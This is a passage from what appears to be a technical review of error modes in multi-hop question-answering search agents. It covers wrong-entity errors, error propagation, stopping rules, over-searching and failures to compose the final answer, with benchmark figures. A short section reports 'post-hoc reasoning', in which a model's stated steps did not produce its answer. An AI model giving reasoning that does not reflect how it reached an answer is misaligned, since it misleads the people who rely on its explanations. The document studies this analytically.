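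Eleanor, like the 6th Earl of Exeter, is a wrong answer that is still on-topic. *NovelHopQA* (2025) gives a similar example, where a model is asked which knight secured a bridge and names Sir Percival instead of Sir Galahad. Easily confused candidates tend to be of the same type, so this fault will often leave the answer on-topic. It leads to an off-topic answer when the agent picks something of another type, such as a person's place of marriage instead of their spouse.

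### When the stated reasoning did not produce the answer

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines "post-hoc reasoning" as steps that a model constructs to justify an answer it has already chosen. These steps can be wrong even when the answer is right.

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B two-hop questions and then each sub-question separately, and found signs of a mismatch between steps and answers. They removed any question that the model could answer without both passages, so memory alone can't explain its success. When the questions and passages were all in English, the model got the first sub-question wrong but the second right in 7% of the cases where it had answered the whole question correctly. The figure reached 33% for questions in Chinese when at least one passage was in another language.

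In these cases, the model apparently used the first passage even though it couldn't name the bridge entity when asked. Meng and colleagues estimated each passage's contribution by removing its words and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer, and the first passage accounted for at least a third of the effect. However, the sub-questions were separate requests, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would have written in the middle of an agent's run.

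A wrong intermediate answer in a trace may therefore have had no effect on the final one. If an agent writes that Beckham's wife is Nicola Peltz and then correctly answers "1974", it can't have based the date on that name. In less obvious cases, someone can change the intermediate answer, rerun the later steps and see whether the final answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a version of this test that works inside the model. It uses facts about invented entities and replaces the internal activity at one stated step with activity from a problem in which one fact differs. If the final answer switches to the one that the altered fact implies, the step was part of the cause.

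Checking for steps that the evidence doesn't support is a weaker test. *StepGap* (2026), an automatic checker that does this, flagged at least one unsupported step in 56 of 69 wrong answers (81%), but also in 12 of 13 correct ones (92%). The sample of correct answers is tiny, and some flags may be false alarms. Even so, finding an unsupported step is little help in judging whether the final answer is wrong.

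### Wrong types and wrong entities

How an intermediate error affects the final answer depends on whether it changes the type of thing the agent is looking for. Both runs below go wrong when the agent tries to identify Beckham's wife. In the first, it mistakes a city for a person, and in the second, it picks the wrong member of her group.

| Step | City taken for a person | Wrong person |
| --- | --- | --- |
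| Observation 1 | A passage about the couple's wedding near Dublin | A passage saying he married one of the Spice Girls, with a list of the members |
| Conclusion 1 | David Beckham's wife is Dublin | David Beckham's wife is Geri Halliwell |
| Task 2 | Find the year of Dublin's birth | Find the year of Geri Halliwell's birth |
| Observation 2 | A history of the city | A passage giving her date of birth as 6 August 1972 |
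| Conclusion 2 | The passage does not mention a birth | Geri Halliwell was born in 1972 |
| Final answer | "Dublin" | "1972" |
| Label | Off-topic | On-topic but wrong |

In the first run, task 2 makes no sense, because cities aren't born. The search can't return what the task asks for, so the agent falls back on the only answer it has. In the second run, task 2 makes sense and the search finds a year, as it did when the agent mistook Nicola Peltz for Beckham's wife.

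There are exceptions in both directions. The agent in the first run might treat "born" as "founded" and answer "988", the traditional date for the founding of Dublin. That is clearly wrong, but it counts as on-topic because it's a year. A wrong entity of the right type can also lead to an off-topic answer if the search finds nothing about it. If the agent had picked a person whose birth date isn't public, it might have returned that person's name. In a bridge-comparison question, following the wrong director could also lead the agent back to a film that the question never offered.

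Checking the type of each intermediate answer can catch a misread word, but not a wrong entity of the right type. *THOR* (2026) describes a system that, like PRISMA, makes this check at every hop. In one of its examples, "Apple" in the question means an album. A system that takes the word in another sense can continue with consistent later steps without detecting the error, but the type check rejects it at the first hop. Another example asks for a novel by an author whom the agent must first identify. If the agent picks the wrong author, it can still find a plausible novel, and both answers would pass the type check because one is an author and the other is a novel. The system in *THOR* therefore also checks that each hop concerns the right entity and that the evidence supports the answer. A team that added only type checks could lower its agent's off-topic rate while the agent still gave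 nearly as many wrong answers.

### How far errors travel

An agent that accepts a wrong intermediate answer may have no way to reconsider it. *GRASP* gives each sub-question to a separate sub-agent, which can repeat its own search but can't revisit an earlier answer. Every later sub-agent then works from the error and uses its full budget on a chain that can no longer succeed.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of inherited errors on 967 four-hop questions, already split into multiple-choice sub-questions. Models worked from either the gold answers to the earlier steps or their own answers. When they answered without writing out their reasoning, the error rate at step 4 was 28.3% with the gold answers and 33.0% with their own. Inherited errors therefore accounted for about a seventh of the failures at that step.

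This probably understates the problem for search agents, because multiple-choice options can help a model recover from an earlier mistake, and search agents don't have them. One question depends on the nationality of the author of *Candida*, George Bernard Shaw, and ends by asking which Irish political party was founded in a certain year. The options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, so a model that had chosen the wrong country could still see that the question was about Ireland. Options of the same type also rule out most off-topic answers, so the experiment can't show how often inherited errors cause such answers.

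Zhan and colleagues found that 0.2% to 1.8% of the actions that deep-research agents planned were based on an earlier hallucination. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the run. Even a low rate per action can affect many runs. At 1%, 100 runs of 40 actions each would contain about 40 such actions.

One way to limit the damage is to generate the final answer without the agent's conclusions. Diehl and Lim's system stores every sentence the agent reads. When the search ends, the system gives the model only the original question and those sentences in a fresh request. In a test that required searching 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs, this raised F1 by 6.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with the answers the agent had proposed. Some of the gain may come from runs where the agent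 ran out of turns before proposing an answer.

Rereading the stored text could fix the Humphrey trace, because both de Bohun sisters appear there. It couldn't fix the Dublin run unless the model already knew Victoria Beckham's year of birth, because the agent never searched for her. When Diehl and Lim repeated the final request on questions with missing passages, only 1.4% of the answers matched the gold answer. Adding the missing passages raised this to 26.8%. If a wrong intermediate answer has led the agent to the wrong pages, the agent has to return to that sub-question and search again from there.

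## Stopping too early and searching too long

After each intermediate answer, an agent must decide whether to search again or give its final answer. It should stop searching once it has a fact for every hop, or once another search is unlikely to find what is missing.

An agent that stops early often returns an intermediate answer as the final one. Depending on the question, that answer is either off-topic, like "Victoria Beckham", or on-topic but wrong, like the 6th Earl of Exeter. Gao and colleagues noticed that ReAct+ tended to stop early when an intermediate answer was already the type the question asked for. If other agents do the same, a team that tracks only off-topic answers will miss many early stops.

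An agent that searches too long wastes time and money. It also fills its context (the text the model works from) with tangential material and may lose track of the original question.

The final answer alone doesn't show whether an agent stopped early or found the missing fact and then returned the wrong item. *MetaRAG* (2026), which describes a training method for search agents, instructs a judge model to say that an agent stopped early if its evidence lacked a necessary entity or attribute, but not if the evidence already supported the right answer and the agent misread it.

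### Off-topic answers in short and long runs

Gao and colleagues compared runs of different lengths on HotpotQA, whose questions need two hops. They found that 21.73% of answers were off-topic in runs with one sub-question, and 44.44% in runs with more than two. Like their other results, these come from a 2023 agent.

These percentages are most likely off-topic rates within each group, meaning that about one in five of the shortest runs and nearly half of the long ones ended in off-topic answers. The 44.44% could instead be the long runs' share of all 108 off-topic answers analysed, since 48 of 108 is 44.44%, but no whole number out of 108 gives 21.73% (23 gives 21.30% and 24 gives 22.22%).

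Gao and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but probably few runs had more than two sub-questions. They report that the off-topic rate rose with every added sub-question, so no group can have had a rate below 21.73%. The overall rate was 23.09%, so at most about 6% of runs, or 30 of 498, can have had more than two sub-questions. Thirty such runs would contain only about 13 of the 115 off-topic answers, and their 44.44% off-topic rate would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. The 6% limit is rough, because different analyses in the paper count 108, 112 and 115 off-topic answers.

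The number of steps also varies with the type of question. In the sample from 2WikiMultiHopQA, bridge-comparison questions had the highest off-topic rate. When asked which of two films had the director who was born first, the agent tended to name the director instead of the film. Plain comparison questions had the second-lowest rate, probably because the question names the possible answers. The sample had 30 questions per type, so one answer changes a rate by more than 3 percentage points.

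### Does a long run make the agent forget the question?

In the long runs, Gao and colleagues saw the agent get stuck in cycles of self-correction, which added noise to its context. They think this eventually made the agent lose track of the original question. They suggest the same cause for bridge-comparison questions, which need at least four sub-questions, but they did not test either suggestion.

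Both results have another explanation. Since every HotpotQA question needs two hops, a run with five sub-questions is usually one in which earlier searches failed. If the agent can't find Victoria Beckham's year of birth, it will search several times and may then return her name because it has no year to give. The missing passage makes the run long and the answer off-topic, even if the agent remembers the question perfectly. Passage errors were also the largest cause of off-topic answers in Gao and colleagues' own analysis. On bridge-comparison questions, the last facts the agent finds are about directors, so an agent that stops just before going back to the film will name a director, even in a short run.

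Newer models handle these questions much better. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made exactly the right hops on 94% to 100% of bridge-comparison questions, the best result for any type. Four hops alone were evidently not too many for them to follow. However, the models were given the passages and didn't have to search, and the figure covers only their hops, not their final answers.

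A better way to separate length from difficulty is to compare short and long runs on the same questions. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, did this with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used a second model to check whether the retrieved evidence covered every hop. The agent almost always stopped of its own accord, but on 51% of HotpotQA questions it did so before the evidence passed this check. The figure was 64% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 79% on MuSiQue. Roh and Han then made the agent continue on the 511 HotpotQA questions that had failed the check:

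| When the run ended | Exact match |
| --- | --- |
| Where the agent chose to stop | 16.2% |
| Once the evidence covered every hop, or at the limit of eight searches | 32.3% |
| At about eight searches, whether or not the evidence was complete | 31.1% |

On the same questions, the longer runs were about twice as accurate. Searching past the point of full coverage lowered the score by 1.2 points, or about six questions. But a separate model wrote the scored answers from the retrieved text, so the scores might not show whether the agent had lost track of the question by the end of a long run. The test is good evidence that extra passages did little harm, but weaker evidence about whether the agent forgot the question.

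Other studies also suggest that longer searches go with harder questions. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, accuracy fell with each additional search, most steeply for the newer reasoning models. Astaraki and colleagues explain that these models had already answered the easier questions in one or two searches, so only the hardest were left for later. Liu and Zhu found that useful evidence on BrowseComp-Plus arrived early or not at all, and that later turns mostly returned redundant snippets. A long run therefore often means that the search has already failed.

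Agents do sometimes drift from the original task, though. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall task. One of its examples is a checking agent that gives too much weight to its own goal of accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. *BOUND* (2026) describes "persistent search drift", in which each search looks reasonable but together the searches lead away from the original target.

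Neither account shows how many off-topic answers come from drift and how many from missing evidence. To test this directly, someone could repeat the original question just before the final answer in a set of long runs, then compare the number of off-topic answers with and without the reminder. Until someone does this, difficulty is the better explanation for most of the gap between short and long runs.

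### Early stops in newer models

Astaraki and colleagues also sorted their chemistry runs, which allowed up to five searches, by how well the model had judged when to stop. A run stopped too early if its evidence was still incomplete and it had used fewer searches than the question had hops. It searched too long if an earlier search had supplied enough evidence. They counted every other run as well judged.

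| Stopping decision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Too early | 61.5% |
| Too late | 73.2% |
| Well judged | 74.2% |

These figures cover only questions that the model couldn't answer from memory. The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so needless searching mainly wasted time and tokens. The "well judged" group also includes runs that used all five searches without finding enough evidence, so runs that stopped at the right point probably did better than 74.2%.

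The 12-point gap between stopping early and stopping late probably overstates the harm of stopping early. Every run includes at least one search, so a run on a one-hop question can never count as stopping early, while a run on a four-hop question can stop early after one, two or three searches. The early group therefore contains a larger share of questions with many hops, which are often harder. This way of counting also helps explain why several models stopped early more often as the number of hops rose. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 showed this pattern strongly while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely stopped early at any number of hops.

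Stopping early can be a good decision if the model does it on the right questions. GPT-5 answered after one search about equally often whether the question had one hop or four, and about 64% of those answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so mostly on questions with one or two hops, and about 79% of those answers were correct. Both figures come from questions the model had got wrong when given the gold passages.

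*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined what 19 models did after finding the evidence they needed. Each of its 1,011 multiple-choice questions starts from one scientific paper, and the agent has to follow citations to one or two others that contain the answer. The middle columns below cover questions that need only one cited paper and show what five of the models did after reading it. The accuracy and cost columns cover all questions.

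| Model | Answered at once | Reflected, then answered | Read more first | Accuracy | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 47% | 0% | 47% | 82.5% | $0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 68% | 32% | 77.5% | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 12% | 49% | 89.1% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 2% | 89% | 54.7% | $0.08 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1% | 3% | 93% | 56.4% | $0.01 |

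Park and colleagues conclude that models from the same family tend to stop searching in similar ways. GPT models commit to an answer early, Claude and GLM models verify first, and DeepSeek and Kimi models search too much. The pattern is only approximate, since GPT-5.3 codex read more as often as it answered at once, and the two Gemini models behave quite differently from each other.

Committing early was riskier when the question needed two papers. In 53% of the runs where GPT-5.4 failed to read both, it found one and then stopped looking. The paper's main text gives a lower range, 34% to 44%, for the two GPT models. DeepSeek-reasoner stopped this way in only 4% of its failed runs, while in 67% it found one paper and kept searching but never reached the other. It missed a needed paper on 44% of these questions, against 36% for GPT-5.4, so searching longer didn't make up for searching less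 well.

The models that over-search have low accuracy partly because the test limits turns, tokens and tool use. Gemini 3 Flash hit the token limit on 28% of questions, and each of these runs counted as wrong. The multiple-choice format also rules out most off-topic answers, so the study can't show whether stopping too early or searching too long produces more of them.

### Searching on when it no longer helps

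For *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, annotators labelled 1,440 outputs from the six models and kept 1,080 after dropping questions whose passages lacked the answer. One of the seven categories is for fully correct reasoning, and the others cover wrong, missing and extra hops and misread questions. The models weren't searching, so an extra hop here means using a document that the question didn't require. Extra hops were the most persistent fault across models and datasets. Answers were wrong more often when the extra hops came before or among the required hops than when they came afterwards. On four-hop questions, 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's outputs had extra hops before or among the required ones.

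The annotators separately flagged "overthinking", meaning irrelevant detail or repeated checking of the same point. They flagged 37% to 62% of answers on MuSiQue, depending on the model, and 12% to 41% on the two easier datasets. The study states that on the easier datasets overthinking almost always led to a wrong answer. That can't be right for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where at least 19% of every model's answers were flagged but most models had near-perfect accuracy. Perhaps most of the few wrong answers involved overthinking, which is a much weaker claim.

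Search agents can also keep searching when the search tool has stopped working. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, replaced an agent's search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. When asked, the models called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but they rarely acted on that judgement. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents chose to answer at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer one. When the program running the agent made it answer, it was right on 114, presumably from memory.

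The same thing happens outside the laboratory. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which analyses more than 14 million real search requests, includes a session in which the agent only slightly reworded its queries from the third to the eighth. Training may encourage this. When *SAAS* (2026) trained a search model with a reward for correct final answers only, the share of cases in which the model kept searching needlessly rose to about 50%. The reward did not measure whether each search was useful. A fixed penalty for each search didn't solve the problem, because the right point to stop shifted as the model improved.

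### Choosing a stopping rule

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit on searches, tokens or time. It keeps a run from going on indefinitely, but it applies regardless of what evidence the agent has found, and an agent that hits the limit without warning may return nothing. An engineer can prevent an empty result by reserving the last turn for an answer.

Telling the agent about the limit helps, but many agents then use all of it. Zhang and colleagues compared this with two ways of applying a rule that the agent must answer after five useless results in a row. One was to state the rule in the prompt, and the other was to enforce it by removing every option except answering. The success rates below are averaged over six situations, in which the search tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or broke down partway.

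| Model | No rule | Limit stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% |

Telling the models the rule did little. Telling them the action limit worked about as well as enforcing the rule, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, but when the tool had failed, the three smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. With the limit doubled from 8 actions to 16, these models made about twice as many calls in that situation and were no more successful, whereas the enforced rule stopped them at the same point as before. Enforcing the rule is therefore better when searches are expensive. Otherwise, stating the limit may be enough, and it is easier. Enforcing the rule requires judging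 every result, which takes an extra request to the model unless the agent already states its judgement in its reasoning.

Forcing an agent to answer when it still lacks a fact it needs could also produce off-topic answers, so the last turn should let it report that it found no answer. Zhang and colleagues counted unanswered questions as wrong, so their results don't reflect the value of admitting that no answer was found.

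Other rules look at whether the evidence is complete. Roh and Han's system, HALT, first predicts from the question what each hop needs to establish. For the Beckham question, this might be that David Beckham is married to a certain person, and that this person was born in a certain year. After each search, a small trained model compares every new sentence with each of these claims and labels it a match, a partial match or no match. The agent stops when every claim has a match. Roh and Han compared this with other rules on an agent based on a 3-billion-parameter model, which otherwise ran to its limit on 78% to 88% of questions:

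| Rule | Searches saved on 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search only when the model is unsure of its next words (FLARE) | 76%, 79%, 72% | Exact match fell by 0.1, 6.3 and 3.2 points |
| Stop when a model judges the evidence sufficient overall | 13%, 28%, 10% | F1 on HotpotQA was 1.9 points lower than with HALT |
| Stop when every predicted claim has a match (HALT) | 17%, 18%, 2% | No loss beyond a 2-point margin |
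| The same, with claims taken from the gold facts | 37%, 45%, 20% | Exact match changed by +1.5, −0.9 and +0.3 points |

The last row requires gold facts, which an agent in use doesn't have. With predicted claims, HALT reduced the average time per HotpotQA question from 47 seconds to 41, but it processed more tokens in total because the checking model reads every retrieved sentence. A single overall judgement needs no training and saved more searches on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, but on HotpotQA it often stopped the agent too soon.

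HALT may be more useful for preventing early stops. When Roh and Han made the 7B agent continue only on questions that failed the check, exact match over all questions rose by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.6 on MuSiQue, again with predicted claims. This required more searches on at least half the questions.

Each question in these tests came with a small set of passages that included the gold ones. When the 3B agent searched all of Wikipedia, the evidence passed the check on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, even with gold claims. HALT would rarely end a run on the open web, so the agent still needs a search limit. When the evidence did pass, 39.1% of answers were correct, compared with 10.9% overall, so a pass is still a useful sign that an answer is more likely to be correct.

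If long runs are unavoidable, an engineer can still keep the context short. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a plain ReAct agent on BrowseComp often ran out of context because every search added the full text of up to ten web pages. Their system, SLIM, returns short snippets, opens only the pages the agent selects, and replaces the whole history with a summary after a set number of turns. With OpenAI's o3, SLIM answered 56% of questions correctly, against 48% for the best alternative at a similar cost. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the shorter search results.

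Summaries can leave out a condition or a promising candidate. In 31% of SLIM's runs, the correct answer appeared in the trace but the agent didn't use it. The summaries may not be the cause, because the figure was 26% for the best alternative, which summarised web pages but not the whole run. Still, keeping the original question word for word outside the summary is a sensible precaution. *BOUND* uses a fuller brief that lists the original target, the key conditions, the confirmed evidence and what is still missing. For the Beckham question, the brief would still list "year of birth" as missing after the agent had found Victoria Beckham. *BOUND* uses these briefs to train models to correct drifting searches, and reports gains on multi-hop questions.

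## Composing the final answer

An agent can reach the last step with every fact it needs and still give the wrong answer. By then its context holds several names, dates and places, and usually only one of them answers the original question. To choose it, the agent has to reread that question, identify the type of answer required, and apply any comparison or condition that its sub-questions didn't cover. It then has to give the item that fits, even if it found a different one last.

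Take the earlier question of whether *La La Land* or *Tenet* has the director born first. Suppose the agent has correctly found that Damien Chazelle, born in 1985, directed *La La Land* and that Christopher Nolan, born in 1970, directed *Tenet*. The answer is *Tenet*, but the agent can miss it in several ways:

| What the agent omits | What it does instead | Final answer | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
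| Going back to the original question | Answers its last sub-question, about Nolan's date of birth | "30 July 1970" | Off-topic |
| Recalling what kind of thing the question asks for | Compares the directors and names the older one | "Christopher Nolan" | Off-topic |
| Applying the comparison | Names the first movie it looked up | "La La Land" | On-topic but wrong |
| Giving the item it worked out | Concludes that the movie is *Tenet*, then copies the last year it found | "1970" | Off-topic |

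"La La Land" is on-topic because the question offers it as an option. An agent that forgets a condition also tends to give an on-topic answer. For example, if a question asks for the year David Beckham's wife turned 30, an agent that finds her year of birth but forgets to add 30 would answer "1974" instead of "2004".

Composition is at fault only if the agent already had the facts. An agent that answers "Victoria Beckham" without having looked for her year of birth has stopped too early. Gao and colleagues attributed only 7% of the off-topic answers they examined to composition. Newer studies attribute a far larger share of all wrong answers to it, but their figures depend heavily on what they count as a failure of composition.

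### The compositionality gap

A model sometimes answers both sub-questions correctly and the whole question wrongly. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

gap = (questions with both sub-questions right but the whole wrong) ÷ (questions with both sub-questions right)

Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, when they tested GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic topics. The models answered from memory, without a search tool.

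Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test on newer models with 18 two-step tasks. In one task, the model sees the title of a book and must give its author's year of birth. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the author is John Boyne and the answer is 1971. The prompt contains ten solved examples and no instructions. They compared the widest range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

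| Model | Compositionality gap |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 31% |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but the gap did not shrink from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version. Reasoning before answering seems to help more, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about o4-mini to rule out other causes. These percentages don't apply directly to multi-hop questions, because two of the four tasks involve no chain of facts. One is to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, and the other is to add 100 to a number and double the result.

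The test is also harder in one respect than an agent's last step, because most of these models had to give the final answer without writing down the intermediate one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. An agent that asks the two sub-questions in turn avoids this problem, because the birthday is already in its context when it composes the answer.

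Meng and colleagues came closer to an agent's situation by giving Gemma 3 27B the two passages that each question required. They report that the model answered both sub-questions correctly for up to 18% of the questions it got wrong. The 18% figure comes from a test in which the question and both passages were in Chinese. The figure was 14% when everything was in English, and between 5% and 11% when at least one passage was in a different language from the question.

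The 18% is therefore not comparable with the gaps in the table. Suppose a model gets both sub-questions right on 600 of 1,000 questions but still answers 60 of those 600 wrongly. It also answers 340 of the other 400 questions wrongly. Its compositionality gap is 60 out of 600, or 10%. By Meng and colleagues' measure, its rate is 60 out of 400 wrong answers (60 plus 340), or 15%. If the model became better at finding facts but no better at composing, the second figure would rise, because fewer of its wrong answers would have other causes.

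Meng and colleagues then tested whether writing out the steps would help. The model answered the first sub-question, then the second with that answer filled in, and then the original question with both sub-questions and its answers shown alongside. On the questions where composition had failed, average token F1 rose from 7.16% to 39.77%. Telling the model to think step by step helped less. The sub-questions came from the dataset, so an agent that has to write its own would probably gain less.

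Even 39.77% is surprisingly low, because the answer to the second sub-question in these questions is also the final answer, so the model only had to repeat it. Supplying the gold answers to both sub-questions made little difference in these cases. The model may have picked the wrong item, but it may also have reworded the right one or given it in the wrong language, either of which lowers token F1. When Meng and colleagues sorted the model's errors on the full two-hop questions, they found both incomplete answers and answers in the wrong language. In some apparent failures of composition, then, the model probably just failed to match the expected wording.

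### Comparing dates

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require a model to compare several dates. One asks the model to put the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War in order. As in the original work on the gap, the models answered from memory.

Because a model can guess a fact correctly once, Yu and colleagues counted a failure only if the model answered correctly about each fact in several wordings, answered every sub-question correctly, and still got the whole question wrong. On questions with two facts, Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47% of the time. All three models scored 88% to 90% on the individual facts, so differences in knowledge don't explain the gap. With six facts, every model that knew enough to be tested failed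 on at least two-thirds of the questions.

The kind of comparison mattered as well as the number of facts. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed on 93% of the 14 questions that required ranking events, but on only 38% of the 13 that required identifying which event came after a given one. These percentages are rough because they come from so few questions.

Much of the difficulty came from answering with too little reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length first, its failure rate on questions with four to eight facts fell from 57–92% to 19–29%, and ranking failures fell to 4%. A smaller prompt change also helped Qwen2.5-7B on 122 questions where it knew all the facts. When asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, it had 26% accuracy and 3% refusals, compared with 20% accuracy and 25% refusals when asked for the answer alone. An agent's last step should therefore let the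 model write out the comparison, as the composition line in a ReAct+ trace does.

Training on similar questions also reduced failures with one method but increased them with another. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for correct final answers cut its failure rate on four-fact questions from 70% to 25%. Training the same model to imitate written-out reasoning raised the rate to 77%.

Yu and colleagues also sorted 251 apparent failures from two smaller sets of questions:

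| What went wrong | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Confused the order of dates or the limits of a period | 88 |
| Gave the wrong type of answer | 31 |
| Refused to answer despite knowing the facts | 27 |
| Lost a fact partway, such as one end of a period | 25 |
| Attached a fact to the wrong thing | 10 |
| Scoring or formatting problem | 70 |

Yu and colleagues consider the first five groups, 181 answers, to be genuine failures of composition. The 88 date errors would normally leave an answer on-topic, because the model still names an event. The 31 wrong-type answers are the closest to off-topic answers and make up 17% of the genuine failures. That share is approximate, because Yu and colleagues say some of the 70 scoring and formatting problems were also type mismatches.

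The total of 181 is probably too high. Yu and colleagues print five examples of genuine failures, and three of them look faulty:

- One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The gold answer is the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the model's answer, Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, also fits.
- Another asks which event occurred between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb. The gold answer is the French Revolution, which came before both.
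- The third asks "What happened before the Panama Canal, the California Gold Rush or the Louisiana Purchase?" If the last two are the options, both are correct. If the question asks what came before all three, the model's answer, the American Revolutionary War, is correct.

The automatic judge was also strict. In a check of 225 answers, chosen to include many hard cases, it accepted only 57% of those a person considered correct. The failure rates for the main set of questions are therefore probably too high as well.

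An experiment by Yu and colleagues is no evidence that models fail to combine facts that a search has already found. They gave Qwen2.5-7B all the facts in the prompt and report that it still failed on 88.9% of the questions whose sub-questions it had answered correctly. Their detailed results contradict this. In one group of 33 questions, the model answered 97% correctly, which is all but one, yet the same table lists 11 failures in that group.

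### When the right item was in the retrieved text

Search agents also give wrong answers when the right one is in front of them. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki and colleagues define a composition failure as a wrong answer despite the correct entity or claim being somewhere in the retrieved text. The model might name a different entity, describe the right one too vaguely, or merge several into one. On average, 87.3% of wrong answers met this definition. The rates for individual models look very different when measured against all 1,186 questions:

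| Model | Wrong answers | Composition failures | Share of wrong answers | Share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 293 | 280 | 95.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 185 | 175 | 94.6% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 214 | 193 | 90.2% | 16.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 251 | 201 | 80.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 | 227 | 163 | 71.8% | 13.7% |

Over all questions, the rates at which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail at composing the final answer differ by about one percentage point. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems much worse when only wrong answers are counted, because GPT-5 had more wrong answers of other kinds, many of them from runs in which it had missed evidence.

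The 87.3% figure is weak evidence about the last step because a text can contain the right item without stating the needed fact, as Mo and colleagues found on MuSiQue. For example, a page that mentions the 1974 World Cup contains the right year for the Beckham question. Longer texts make such coincidences more likely. Each search in this study returned ten passages of about 220 words, so a run with five searches could retrieve up to about 11,000 words of text about chemistry.

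The right passage may also no longer have been in the context when the model composed its answer. A run counts as a composition failure if the evidence was in the context at any step, but the system kept at most two passages from each earlier search. A passage that ranked fifth in the second search would have been dropped by the time the model composed its answer after the fourth search.

In other runs, the mistake came before composition. For example, an agent may run three searches on the wrong family of compounds and then name one of those compounds, which is consistent with its earlier mistake. Fixation on a similar but wrong entity affected 24% of Mistral Large's questions. If those runs failed about as often as they did for the other models, more than half of its wrong answers involved fixation. Since 95.6% of its wrong answers also count as composition failures, the two categories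 must overlap heavily.

Astaraki and colleagues tried to exclude retrieval problems by looking at runs that had retrieved every hop, and report a rate of 58.6%. This is most likely the share of all wrong answers that were composition failures with every hop retrieved. Dividing by only the wrong answers from those runs should have given a rate above 87.3%, because complete evidence nearly always includes the right item. The stricter figure has the same weakness, because a hop counts as retrieved if a passage merely mentions the hop's key entity or relation.

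In the same study's control with gold passages and added reasoning, the three models still got 17% to 22% of the questions wrong, which gives a better idea of the size of the problem. Missing evidence can't explain these errors, but they include misread passages as well as bad composition.

Astaraki and colleagues don't separate off-topic answers from other wrong answers. In chemistry questions, the wrong answer is often another compound or class of compounds, as when the model answered "phosphines", so many of these answers were probably on-topic.

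### Valid parts, wrong whole

An agent can also ask sensible sub-questions and answer them, but combine the results in the wrong order. In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) found examples in a pilot study of systems that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their main test used 100 questions about a database of US bridges. One component split a question into sub-questions, others wrote a query for each, and a composer merged the queries into one.

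Annotators checked 258 sub-questions from 82 of the questions and judged 250 of them valid (96.9%). A sub-question counted as valid if it was a relevant and logically correct step towards the answer, even if the query written for it failed. A set of valid sub-questions could still be incomplete or in the wrong order.

One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. The system should have ranked all the states and then kept the top 15. The composer kept the top 15 first and ranked only those. A smaller example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose there are five states and the question asks for the two with the most bridges:

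| State | Bridges | Average age in years | Age rank among all five | Age rank after keeping two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50,000 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 40,000 | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 20,000 | 60 | 1 | Dropped |
| D | 10,000 | 50 | 2 | Dropped |
| E | 5,000 | 30 | 5 | Dropped |

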